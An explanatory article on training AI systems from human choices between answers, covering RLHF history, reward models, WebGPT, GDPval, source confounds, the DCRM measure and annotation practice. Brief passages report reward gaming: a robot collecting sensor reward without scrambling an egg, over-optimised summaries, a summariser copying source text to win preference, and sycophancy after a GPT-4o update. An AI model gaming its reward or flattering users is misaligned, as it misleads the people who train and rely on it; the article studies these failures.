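# Training AI systems on human preferences between answers, and finding what makes the preferred answers better

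## What it means to train a system on people's choices between answers

To train an AI system on human preferences, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers gather many thousands of these choices and adjust the system until it tends to produce the kind of answers people pick. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and receives a number, called the reward, for each attempt; in RLHF, the reward comes from people's judgements. RLHF helps turn a large language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text, into an assistant that answers questions.

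Developers need people's judgements because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A chess program can earn a point for a win, but success at many other tasks is harder to define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. If the reward is based on the robot's sensor readings, the robot will often learn to collect it without scrambling the egg properly. The quality of text is also hard to measure. Researchers on summarisation have long relied on ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE scores with human judges' preferences between pairs of summaries. They matched about 57 per cent of the time when the summaries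 came from models that had only learned to imitate human ones, and about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, when they came from the team's better models.

People can often see which of two answers is better even when they could have written neither. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert treats this as a core reason the method works. For example, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which is hard for a person to demonstrate in a body like that and hard to write a reward for. The researchers instead watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one they preferred. After about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

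### Imitation and comparison

The obvious alternative is imitation, in which a person writes a good answer, called a demonstration, and developers train the model to give those exact words a high probability. This works well enough that most preference training for language models starts from a model already trained on demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues list three faults in imitation. The training penalizes an invented fact no more than a harmless choice of synonym. The model learns from careless demonstrations as well as careful ones. And when the model writes on its own, it builds on its own earlier words, so a small mistake can lead to text unlike anything in the demonstrations.

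A perfect imitator would write just as its demonstrators do, mistakes included, and people comparing the two would pick each about half the time. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) therefore says that training on demonstrations alone is "unlikely to lead far beyond human performance". It adds that an imitator can still be preferred more than 50 per cent of the time if it is more consistent than the people it copies. For example, a mistake that one demonstrator in twenty makes will rarely be the model's most likely next word. The paper's own question-answering model, trained on demonstrations and then improved using learned preferences, beat its human demonstrators in 56 per cent of comparisons.

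Unlike a demonstration, a comparison gives the system an answer to move away from as well as one to move towards. People can also compare the system's own answers, including ones better than any the demonstrators wrote. Stiennon and colleagues compared the two kinds of training by win rate, the share of comparisons in which an answer, or a kind of answer, is preferred. Against summaries written by people, a model trained on preferences had a win rate of 61 per cent, while a model ten times its size trained to imitate such summaries had a win rate of 43 per cent.

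Some of that advantage came from length, since the models had learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced it by about five points, though the team's larger model still won around 65 per cent of the time. The models were also competing against modest human summaries, which Reddit users had attached to their own posts. The researchers could not afford to collect an equal quantity of high-quality demonstrations, so it is unclear how much of the gap better imitation would have closed. The experiment does show that a model can surpass the people whose summaries it first learned from, as judged by the people comparing the summaries. Training on comparisons is still limited by people's ability to recognise a good answer, though this limit is usually higher than the one set by their ability to write one.

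### One question, from two answers to a changed system

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked their models what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed. Suppose a system answers this question twice. The answers differ because a language model picks each next word partly by chance. The short answer is that the pumpkin will burst. The long one is that the result depends on the weight of the ball, the force of the impact, the distance and much else, so nobody can predict it accurately. Both answers are machine-generated variants, but in other set-ups one might be a demonstration.

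An evaluator reads two answers to the same question and picks the one they prefer. The question, the two answers and a label recording the choice make up a preference pair. A system learns very little from one pair, so developers collect many. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank answers to some 33,000 prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types).

Developers then use the choices to train a second model, the reward model. They typically start from a copy of the language model and alter it to output a single number instead of text. They adjust it until the chosen answer in each pair tends to score higher than the rejected one. The reward model can then score answers that no evaluator has seen. If the evaluators leaned towards cautious answers on other questions too, cautious wording will raise an answer's score, whether the answer is about pumpkins or anything else.

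The next step trains the system itself. It answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Anyone who asks about the pumpkin is then more likely to get the long, cautious reply. Nobody has to judge the answers at this stage, and Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Developers use a reward model because reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people could supply. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1 per cent of what their systems did. A penalty keeps the system close to the reference model, which is the system as it was before preference training. Developers can then collect new choices between the changed system's answers and repeat the process.

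### From paired comparisons to InstructGPT

The statistics behind this are much older than language models. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to place things on a scale by asking people only which of two had more of some quality. He reasoned that because people's judgements waver, how often they pick one thing over another shows how far apart the two are on the scale. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a related rule, now known as the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving an estimate of who will win.

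Christiano and colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind combined this statistical idea with modern neural networks in 2017. Besides the backflip, they tried eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games, hiding the true score from the system. They asked people to compare clips rather than rate them on a scale because the comparisons were far more consistent. With 700 comparisons, the systems did nearly as well on the robot tasks as systems trained on the true score. The games were harder, and even with 5,500 human comparisons the system never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because very short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

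Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to produce continuations that evaluators preferred to the original model's at least 86 per cent of the time. They also tried to train it to write summaries, but had problems. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation with larger models and much closer supervision of the evaluators.

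In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, extended this training from single tasks to almost anything the company's customers typed, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Evaluators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, evaluators preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3 first received some examples of how to follow instructions. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computing that had gone into GPT-3, so OpenAI could make a product that people liked better with little extra computing. ChatGPT came out of the same line of work.

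Developers now use two other signals alongside human preferences. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, they can reward correctness directly. Lambert's 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes preferences as the signal to use when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better. Even then, a language model acting as a model judge may compare the answers instead of a person, partly because of cost. Lambert puts a fairly small contract for human comparisons at about $500,000, and many teams new to the method do without them. He writes that outsiders don't know the exact balance between human and model feedback in the latest leading systems. As of 2026, no open model had been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

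### Score, choice and quality

A reward model's score, a person's choice and an answer's quality are different things, though they are easy to confuse. The score is a prediction of what evaluators would choose. The choice records that a particular person, working under particular instructions, picked one answer over another. The answer's quality depends on things such as whether it is true and does what the user needed.

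When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest InstructGPT model gave a long reply listing unpredictable factors. Ouyang and colleagues count this as a mistake, since the pumpkin would very likely explode. They suspect that because they had told evaluators to reward "epistemic humility", evaluators may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to score such answers higher. If they are right, the reward model's scores agreed with the evaluators' choices, but the user still got a worse answer.

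A reward model's scores can also differ from people's choices. Stiennon and colleagues had evaluators improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, other evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6 per cent of the time. Length is a feature, or describable property, of an answer, and the reward model favoured it more than people did. Such a gap matters more once a system is trained to raise its score. The same team found that light training against a reward model improved summaries, while heavy training made evaluators like them less even as the predicted preference stayed high, a problem called over-optimisation.

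The gap between choice and quality is harder to detect, because the evaluators' choices are also the measure of quality. In 2019, a model trained to summarise text mostly copied it, using whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. Evaluators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles, which made the model appear far better than people at summarising. A simple program that always copied the first three sentences did even better against the human summaries, winning 97 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 89 per cent for news.

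Ziegler and colleagues had told evaluators to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and evaluators can quickly check that a sentence is a copy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by imitation. They still concluded that the evaluators had been judging something other than the quality the model was meant to learn. They also warned against testing a model with the same evaluators whose choices trained it, because the results can show little more than that the training has fitted those people's habits.

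People's choices can still carry information about quality. On tasks where the answer should contain only information the user supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Anyone can check this improvement without asking which answer people preferred.

Such checks need a standard that does not depend on the evaluators' choices, and some questions have a firmer standard than others. For the pumpkin, there is a correct answer. Stiennon and colleagues judged summaries by how faithfully they convey the post to someone who cannot read it, which leaves room for judgement but still rules out many summaries. For poems, it is hard to say what "in fact better" could mean beyond the considered opinion of readers, so the choice of readers matters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluators were mostly English-speaking contractors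 in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written.

A choice is also relative to the answers offered. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. An evaluator who picks the less misleading of two false answers has done the job properly, and the reward model will learn to score that answer above the other.

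## Where the two answers come from

An evaluator can only choose between the two answers shown, so how developers pair the answers limits what can be learned from the choice. The pair can be one answer from a person and one from a model, two answers from the same model, one answer from each of two models, or an answer and an edited version of it.

Nakano and colleagues, who built WebGPT, illustrate their system with the question of how to train the crows in your neighbourhood to bring you gifts. Suppose a model and a person who has fed crows for years both answer it. The person may include things the model would never write, such as how long the birds took to trust her. If the evaluator prefers her answer, the model is trained towards something it wouldn't have produced itself. The pair also shows how the model's answer compares with a person's. But the two answers will probably differ in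 length, layout, tone, spelling and facts, and it's impossible to tell from one choice which difference decided it. Collecting more pairs only partly helps, because some differences recur every time. If people nearly always write plain paragraphs and the model nearly always uses bullet points, evaluators who prefer the people's answers will seem to prefer plain paragraphs, even if they chose those answers for another reason.

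Two answers from the same model have most features in common, so those features rarely explain why an evaluator prefers one. For example, one answer might advise putting out peanuts for crows at the same time each day, while the other doesn't. The evaluator's choice then shows what the model should do more often. This comparison is close to what the reward model will later have to judge. The drawback is that both answers are limited to what the model can produce. If all its answers make the same false claim about crows, no choice between them can count against that claim. For the same reason, researchers can learn little from such pairs about features that the model seldom varies.

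Answers from two models cover a wider range, since one model may get right what the other gets wrong. Developers can also reuse such pairs to train any later model. Nakano and colleagues trained their reward models on answers from models of several sizes, trained in several ways, because they had collected many of these comparisons to test settings and did not want to waste them. However, each model has its own style, so differences that recur from pair to pair are a problem here too.

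Editing an answer removes most of them. Suppose an editor corrects one wrong fact in the crow answer and changes nothing else. An evaluator who prefers the new version is almost certainly responding to the correction. But the choice can't show whether a completely different answer would have been better, and it only tests a difference that somebody thought to make.

### WebGPT against its demonstrators and against Reddit

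WebGPT searched the web through a text-only browser, copied passages as references and wrote an answer from them. People using the same browser produced about 6,000 demonstrations for it to imitate, 92 per cent of them answering questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. Evaluators then compared about 21,500 pairs of model-written answers, 98 per cent of them to ELI5 questions. Nakano and colleagues trained the final reward models on about 16,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation. The reward models therefore never learned from a choice between a human answer and a model answer. The team used such comparisons to evaluate the system.

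The best WebGPT model was the largest GPT-3, trained to imitate the demonstrations. For each question it wrote 64 answers, and the system kept the one the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-n sampling, worked better than reinforcement learning in this project.

In one test, evaluators compared this model's answers with the demonstrators' answers to new questions. Both sets of answers had references, and the evaluators followed the same procedure as in the training comparisons. They preferred the model's answers 56 per cent of the time.

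The team also compared the model's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. It removed citations, because Reddit users seldom give them and they would have revealed which answer was the model's. The team was also concerned that its detailed criteria might not match what ordinary users want, so it hired new contractors who had never seen the criteria and gave them minimal instructions. These contractors preferred the model's answers 69 per cent of the time. Answers from the best earlier system, built by other researchers, had been preferred to Reddit answers 23 per cent of the time.

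Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful, although 69 per cent looks more impressive. They give four reasons. Checking an answer's facts without references is hard and often takes expertise, even with a search engine. It is also hard to know what standard evaluators are applying when they have only minimal instructions. Removing the references only partly disguised the model, because its style still differed from that of Reddit users, whereas the demonstrators wrote much as the model did. Finally, people on ELI5 want original, simplified explanations, but the team did not want its evaluators to reward those qualities, and many questions there get only a few low-effort replies.

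These are good reasons to distrust the 69 per cent, but the 56 per cent has a weakness like the one Ziegler and colleagues warned of. The evaluators applied much the same criteria that the reward model had learned from, so their choices mainly show that the model had become better at meeting OpenAI's criteria than the people OpenAI hired to meet them. The Reddit test was closer to an independent check, though it compared the model with weaker opponents.

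Nakano and colleagues also tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions chosen because some people answer them wrongly due to a common misconception. Its answers were true 75 per cent of the time, and both true and informative 54 per cent of the time. The model did better than GPT-3 but worse than people, even though people had preferred its answers to those its demonstrators wrote.

### Professionals and readers

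*The Generative AI Paradox*, by West, Lu and colleagues (2023), gives another reason to interpret such wins carefully. Models of that time could produce better answers than people while doing worse than people on tests of understanding the same kind of answer. Someone who writes a good answer about crows can usually spot a bad one too, but we can't assume this of a model just because its answer won.

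*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) moved the contest from forum questions to professional work. The OpenAI researchers recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the finished work a professional produced. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. One task for accountants, which *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses as an example, is a profit-and-loss report for a music tour.

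For 220 of these tasks, experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with the models', all unlabelled. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6 per cent of the time.

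This score is not directly comparable with WebGPT's, because it counts a tie as a success, while Nakano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win. A model that wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 40 is level with its opponents. It would score 50 per cent by WebGPT's method but 60 per cent on GDPval. Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6 per cent therefore means that the professional's work won outright slightly more than half the time.

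Scores have risen steeply since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives GPT-5.5 84.9 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3 per cent, so the professional's work beat GPT-5.5's about 15 per cent of the time. OpenAI does not give a separate figure for ties, which would show how often GPT-5.5's work was better, or say whether experts or a model did the grading. *Joules-to-GDP*, an outside study that used model judges for the same kind of comparison, checked 32 of the judges' decisions against human experts, who agreed with 23.

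OpenAI's later announcements put more weight on comparisons between models. In July 2026, *GPT‑5.6* reported results on a variant called GDPval-AA v2 as Elo points, a rating system also used in chess. In November, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described an internal GDPval v2 based on longer projects, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra. These results show which model is ahead, but not how either would do against a professional.

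The experts also explained their choices, and their reasons show that one win rate can combine several qualities. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was especially good at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, including black squares in more than half of its PDFs. Patwardhan and colleagues then wrote a prompt telling it to check its work and look at each page as an image. The black squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five points. Some of this gain presumably came from tidier files, though the prompt also asked for correct content. The experts were right to care about layout, since it is part of making a slide deck. But a developer who saw only their choices could not tell whether the model had become better at analysis.

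Preferences in literary writing can depend on who is reading. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports 10,920 choices between excerpts by expert writers and excerpts by AI models, made by 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing (an MFA) and 516 college-educated general readers. When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, with odds six to eight times higher for both style and quality. General readers had no clear preference on style but preferred the AI excerpts on quality, choosing them in 50 to 62 per cent of comparisons depending on the model. The general readers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance.

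So developers who trained a system on these pairs could push it towards the experts' prose or away from it, depending on which readers they hired. The trained readers' verdict also applies only to models working from prompts. As the title indicates, readers preferred the models' writing to the experts' when the researchers trained the models on the authors' books.

Recognising whether a person or a machine wrote a text may also affect which text people choose. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, asked 19 specialists in language technology to tell human from machine text in nine languages. They were right 87.6 per cent of the time on average. Ten annotators then said which text they preferred in Chinese, Russian and Arabic. They could pick the human text, a machine text from an ordinary prompt, a machine text from a prompt asking for more human-like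 writing, or none.

Readers preferred the human text in about half the cases. On Chinese questions and essays, where they could identify the human text almost perfectly, they generally preferred it. On texts that were harder to identify, such as Russian and Arabic summaries, they preferred the machine text at least two-thirds of the time. Among readers of the same Russian news articles, one who identified every human article preferred the human ones, while two who were less accurate preferred the machine ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that people have a social or psychological bias towards writing by their peers, but tend to prefer machine text when they can't tell which is which.

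The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. There were two machine texts for every human one, so annotators who picked among the three at random would also choose a machine text two-thirds of the time. Human writing may also be easier to identify because it is better. Wang and colleagues found that it contained more exact names, dates and figures, and a reader could reasonably prefer a text for those details and also use them to guess who wrote it. Emotional questions from the Chinese forum are another exception, since three of four annotators preferred the machine's replies. Their feedback suggested that this was partly because some human replies were mean-spirited. The Russian news comparison avoids some of these problems, but it involved only three people.

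### When one source always wins

Suppose a developer assumes that people write better answers than the model and labels the human answer as the winner in every pair. This saves money because nobody has to compare the answers. But a reward model can then predict every label by detecting which answer a person wrote, without learning what makes an answer accurate or useful. A system trained on its scores may learn to sound human without giving better answers. This problem is the source confound, in which training cannot separate an answer's source from its quality because the two always go together in the data.

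Using evaluators' actual choices reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If human answers win 70 per cent of the time, a rule that always favours them still predicts 70 per cent of the choices. And if evaluators favour answers they recognise as human, as Wang and colleagues suspect, training on those choices will reward signs of human authorship.

Some of those marks are worth learning, such as giving exact names and dates, provided the system gets them right. Others are accidents. The human texts that Wang and colleagues studied contained typos, grammatical errors and hashtags, and were often one large block of plain text, possibly because of how people had collected and converted them. A system trained to resemble these texts could learn to leave out useful paragraph breaks because a program had removed them from the originals.

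Hiding the source of an answer is hard. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from file names but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who had seen enough of these answers could guess which ones came from a machine.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, came close to isolating the confound, though they compared answers from two models instead of from a person and a machine. They collected answers to 60,000 prompts from Google's Gemma-2-9B and the weaker Mistral-7B. In one dataset, they paired one answer from each model and labelled the one that a reward model scored higher as the winner. In another, they used the same pairs but always labelled Gemma's answer as the winner. They also built datasets in which both answers came from the same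 model, which was Gemma, Mistral or the model they were about to train. For these, they drew five answers to each prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

They then trained small models directly on the pairs, without using a reward model during training. The table gives results for two of Meta's models, LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3.2-1B. Edit distance is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one answer into the other. Score gap is the difference between the reward model's scores for the winner and the loser. The win rates, adjusted for length, show how often a model judge preferred the trained model's answer to one from a version of GPT-4.

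| Training pairs | Edit distance | Score gap | LLaMA-2 win rate (%) | LLaMA-3.2 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Two answers from the model itself | 427 / 434 | 0.028 / 0.042 | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Two answers from Gemma | 370 | 0.017 | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Two answers from Mistral | 526 | 0.021 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Gemma against Mistral, reward model picks | 542 | 0.020 | 14.1 | 20.0 |
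| Gemma against Mistral, Gemma always wins | 542 | 0.010 | 13.3 | 10.3 |

*Where a cell has two figures, the first is for LLaMA-2 and the second for LLaMA-3.2.*

The reward model had labelled Gemma's answer the winner in roughly 70 per cent of the mixed pairs, so always labelling it the winner changed only about 30 per cent of the labels. Training on the reward model's labels improved both LLaMA models on all four scores that Huang and Goyal measured. When Gemma's answer was always the winner, six of the eight scores, four for each model, fell below their starting point.

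The damage might come only from giving many pairs the wrong label, but Huang and Goyal also found that the trained models picked up differences in style between the two sources, as the source confound would predict. For example, Gemma's answers contained more emojis, and training carried this over. Huang and Goyal note that always favouring one source can still work, as it has in self-play fine-tuning, which always treats the system's own answer as the loser.

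### Useful and irrelevant differences

Huang and Goyal explain their results by the share of the differences within a pair that are worth learning. If two answers to a factual question differ in accuracy, the system should learn from that difference. If they also differ in tone, layout and the order of their points, training will push the system on these as well. The researchers devised a measure called distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM, to compare the useful part with the whole:

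DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here r is the winner's score minus the loser's, and stands for the useful difference. The function σ turns r into the Bradley–Terry probability that an evaluator would choose the winner. Two equally good answers give 0.5, so subtracting 0.5 makes the top line zero when there is nothing useful to learn. If the answer labelled as the winner has the lower score, the result is negative.

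The denominator measures the total distance between the two answers. The edit distance, e, covers differences in wording, length and order. The other distance, p, is the absolute difference between the log probabilities that the reference model gives the two answers. Two answers can share hardly any words and still be equally probable, so p measures something that e doesn't. The 1 prevents division by zero.

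A pair therefore has a high DCRM if the answers are similar but one scores clearly higher. Pairs in which both answers came from the same model had the highest DCRM on average. Mixed pairs had a lower average, and those in which Gemma always won had the lowest, because many of their preferred answers had the lower score. Across a larger set of trained models, the correlation between the average DCRM of the training data and the improvement in win rate was 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.43 for the score gap alone, and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances, so models tended to improve less when the answers were further apart.

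So DCRM predicted improvement only slightly better than distance alone. Even a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variation between the trained models. The gains also levelled off at high values of DCRM, and Huang and Goyal suspect this reflects the limits of the reward model.

The researchers also tested DCRM as a practical way to choose pairs. From several answers to each prompt, they took the two with the highest DCRM instead of the two with the widest score gap. For LLaMA-3.2's own answers, this reduced the average edit distance from 434 to 356 and the score gap from 0.042 to 0.036. Models trained on the new pairs improved in every setting, so the greater similarity between answers more than made up for the smaller score gap.

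It is less clear that the benefit comes from drawing both answers from one model. Pairs of a model's own answers and pairs of Gemma's answers worked well for training, but pairs of Mistral answers beat the mixed pairs on only three of eight scores. The two answers in a Mistral pair also differed in wording almost as much as those in a mixed pair. Huang and Goyal picked the best and worst of five answers when both came from one model, but drew only one answer from each model for the mixed pairs, so part of the advantage may come from having more answers to choose from.

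DCRM would seem to favour edited pairs. Suppose two separately generated answers have a score gap of 0.03, an edit distance of 430 and a probability gap of 30. Now suppose an editor changes 20 tokens of an answer, producing a score gap of 0.01 and a probability gap of 5. The edited pair has about six times the DCRM, even though its score gap is a third as large. This is an extrapolation, because the datasets Huang and Goyal compared consisted of separately generated answers.

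DCRM also depends on how well the reward model's scores reflect useful differences. If the reward model gives higher scores to long answers, as Stiennon and colleagues found theirs did, extra length will widen the score gap and DCRM will partly count it as a useful difference. Edit distance is also a rough measure. Swapping two paragraphs about crows changes many tokens but may make no difference to the reader, while changing one word could make safe advice about feeding crows harmful.

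## How people's choices are collected, and how far they agree

A label records which of two answers was preferred but little about how the choice was made. Evaluators follow instructions that someone else wrote and choose from a fixed set of replies. Developers usually combine several people's choices on the same pair and may discard those that don't match the rest.

### One comparison from start to finish

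Few companies publish their procedures, but the chip maker NVIDIA has released the guidelines behind a large set of preference pairs. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected choices on about 40,000 pairs of answers. Most of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and two different models answered each one. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions compared the answers, with three to five judging each pair independently. Two outside companies supplied these evaluators, Scale AI for general, scientific and coding questions and Translated for questions in other languages. Evaluators needed a relevant degree to judge scientific questions and experience as a software engineer to judge code.

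Evaluators first decide whether to judge the pair. Under the guidelines, they should skip prompts that contain personal details, ask for medical, legal or financial advice, or need knowledge of events after July 2024, among other things. This avoids some risks, but it also means the data contains no choices between good and bad medical advice.

They then score each answer separately from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and write a short passage defending the helpfulness score. They may check facts with a search engine but may not use a language model. They compare the two answers only after this. They can say that one answer is much better, better or slightly better than the other, or that neither is valid, but they cannot choose a tie. Finally, they explain the choice in 10 to 50 words.

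Under the guidelines, evaluators should also judge helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and weigh each mistake by its effect on the answer. For example, suppose a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer says that Spain won on 13 July in Munich, which gets the date and the city wrong. The other says that England won on 14 July in Berlin, which gets only the winner wrong. Evaluators should prefer the first answer, because the user asked about the winner. Length should normally make no difference, but evaluators who think two answers are equally good should slightly prefer the shorter one. So if this data shows a mild preference for short answers, some of it may come from NVIDIA's instructions rather than the evaluators' own taste.

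*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier NVIDIA project with the same seven replies. The project left out ties to make evaluators choose and look harder for small differences. This seems to have worked to some extent. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, evaluators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, did allow ties. Some people never declared a tie, while others did so for as many as a quarter of the pairs, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. But when ties are left out, evaluators with no preference must still name a winner, and they may do so because of the order of the answers or for no reason.

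In the earlier project, evaluators preferred the second answer in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. They may have remembered the second answer better, or the stronger models may have appeared second more often. Randomising the order stops a preference for the second answer from favouring one model. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average preference was almost exactly midway between the two answers.

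NVIDIA then turns each choice into a number, from −3 if the first answer is much better to 3 if the second is. It keeps the three choices closest to one another and averages them. If those three differ by more than two points, it drops the pair. If five evaluators give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, NVIDIA keeps the first three, and the label records that the first answer is better. The label doesn't show that two of the five people preferred the second answer, one of them strongly.

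Other teams try to settle annotators' disagreements before the judgements enter the data. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese project with 29 full-time annotators. Two of them judge each prompt independently, and they must agree 90 per cent of the time. When they differ, they discuss the case and reach a consensus based on the guidelines rather than personal judgement. The developers decide the hardest cases. Reviewers then check 30 per cent of the work, and the project tests the reviewers by mixing in comparisons that several teams have already settled.

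The instructions often change during collection. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers choices in weekly batches over about six weeks. Developers expect to discard more of the early batches, which arrive while they and the vendor are still working out what the task should be.

### Who does the choosing

Trained contractors like NVIDIA's see both answers in full, know the rules and have time to check facts. But the questions aren't their own, so they have to guess what the user needed. They also have a reason to choose whatever the guidelines seem to favour, because the client may reject their work. This may be why the InstructGPT evaluators apparently rewarded hedging about the pumpkin.

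The company that manages the contractors may also affect their choices. Scale AI's evaluators mostly called one answer "better", while Translated's gave more hedged judgements. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train people to judge more firmly, though Translated's evaluators may instead have had easier questions, on which the two models did about equally well. The mix of countries also differed by subject. Americans made up 57 per cent of the evaluators for general questions but only 25 per cent for code, where 20 per cent were in India and 15 per cent in Egypt. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale AI commissioned, found that 84 per cent of the American annotators it surveyed had at least a bachelor's degree.

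Crowdworkers pick up short tasks on open marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes these marketplaces from newer platforms that offer only data labelling. Crowdworkers often compare the same two answers as a contractor would, but with only a few minutes' training. When a task pays a fixed sum, they earn more per hour by finishing quickly. This tempts them to choose answers for qualities they can see at a glance, such as a confident tone or a neat layout, rather than spend five minutes checking accuracy.

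Researchers try to counter this with fair pay and test questions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of text labelling, paid $12 an hour and included four test questions on which earlier annotators had agreed almost completely. Poor vetting is expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked 41 crowdworkers to work out whether "they" meant one person or several, and discarded the work of 23 of them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from about $41 to $93.

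Experts can catch mistakes that other evaluators miss, but they may also reward the conventions of their profession. They are also slow. GDPval's experts took over an hour on each comparison, whereas the Chinese annotators averaged about 12 minutes for each set of three answers. At the pace the crowdworkers in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) read, two answers of average length would take roughly a minute and a half. They earned $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons.

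Volunteers make their choices on public sites such as Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Visitors type in any question they like, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Unlike contractors, they know what the asker meant, because they wrote the question themselves. But nobody gives them guidelines or pays them to check facts, so an answer that only sounds right can easily win. Visitors are also unlikely to be typical users, and they may ask questions to test the models rather than because they need answers.

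Companies also collect choices from people using their products. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. In one example from Lambert's own use, the two were so alike that his choice would have meant little. More often, an app asks for a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer. This does not produce a preference pair, and a user may give a thumbs up to an answer they would have rejected if shown a better one. Most people don't rate most answers, so the ratings come disproportionately from users who feel strongly.

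Users have the advantage of knowing why they asked, and they can sometimes report that the code ran or that the advice worked. But they also respond to things outside the text. Lambert notes that people may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly. Users who have stated an opinion may also reward an answer for agreeing with it, a risk that became well known after OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o. It is therefore still an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Having someone else judge them might reduce sycophancy, but that person wouldn't know what the writer wanted.

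### How often people agree

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two people choose the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues reported about 73 per cent agreement among the contractors who trained InstructGPT in 2022. For Anthropic's helpfulness data from the same year, de Langis and colleagues cite 63 per cent agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. Both figures are lower than they sound, because two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

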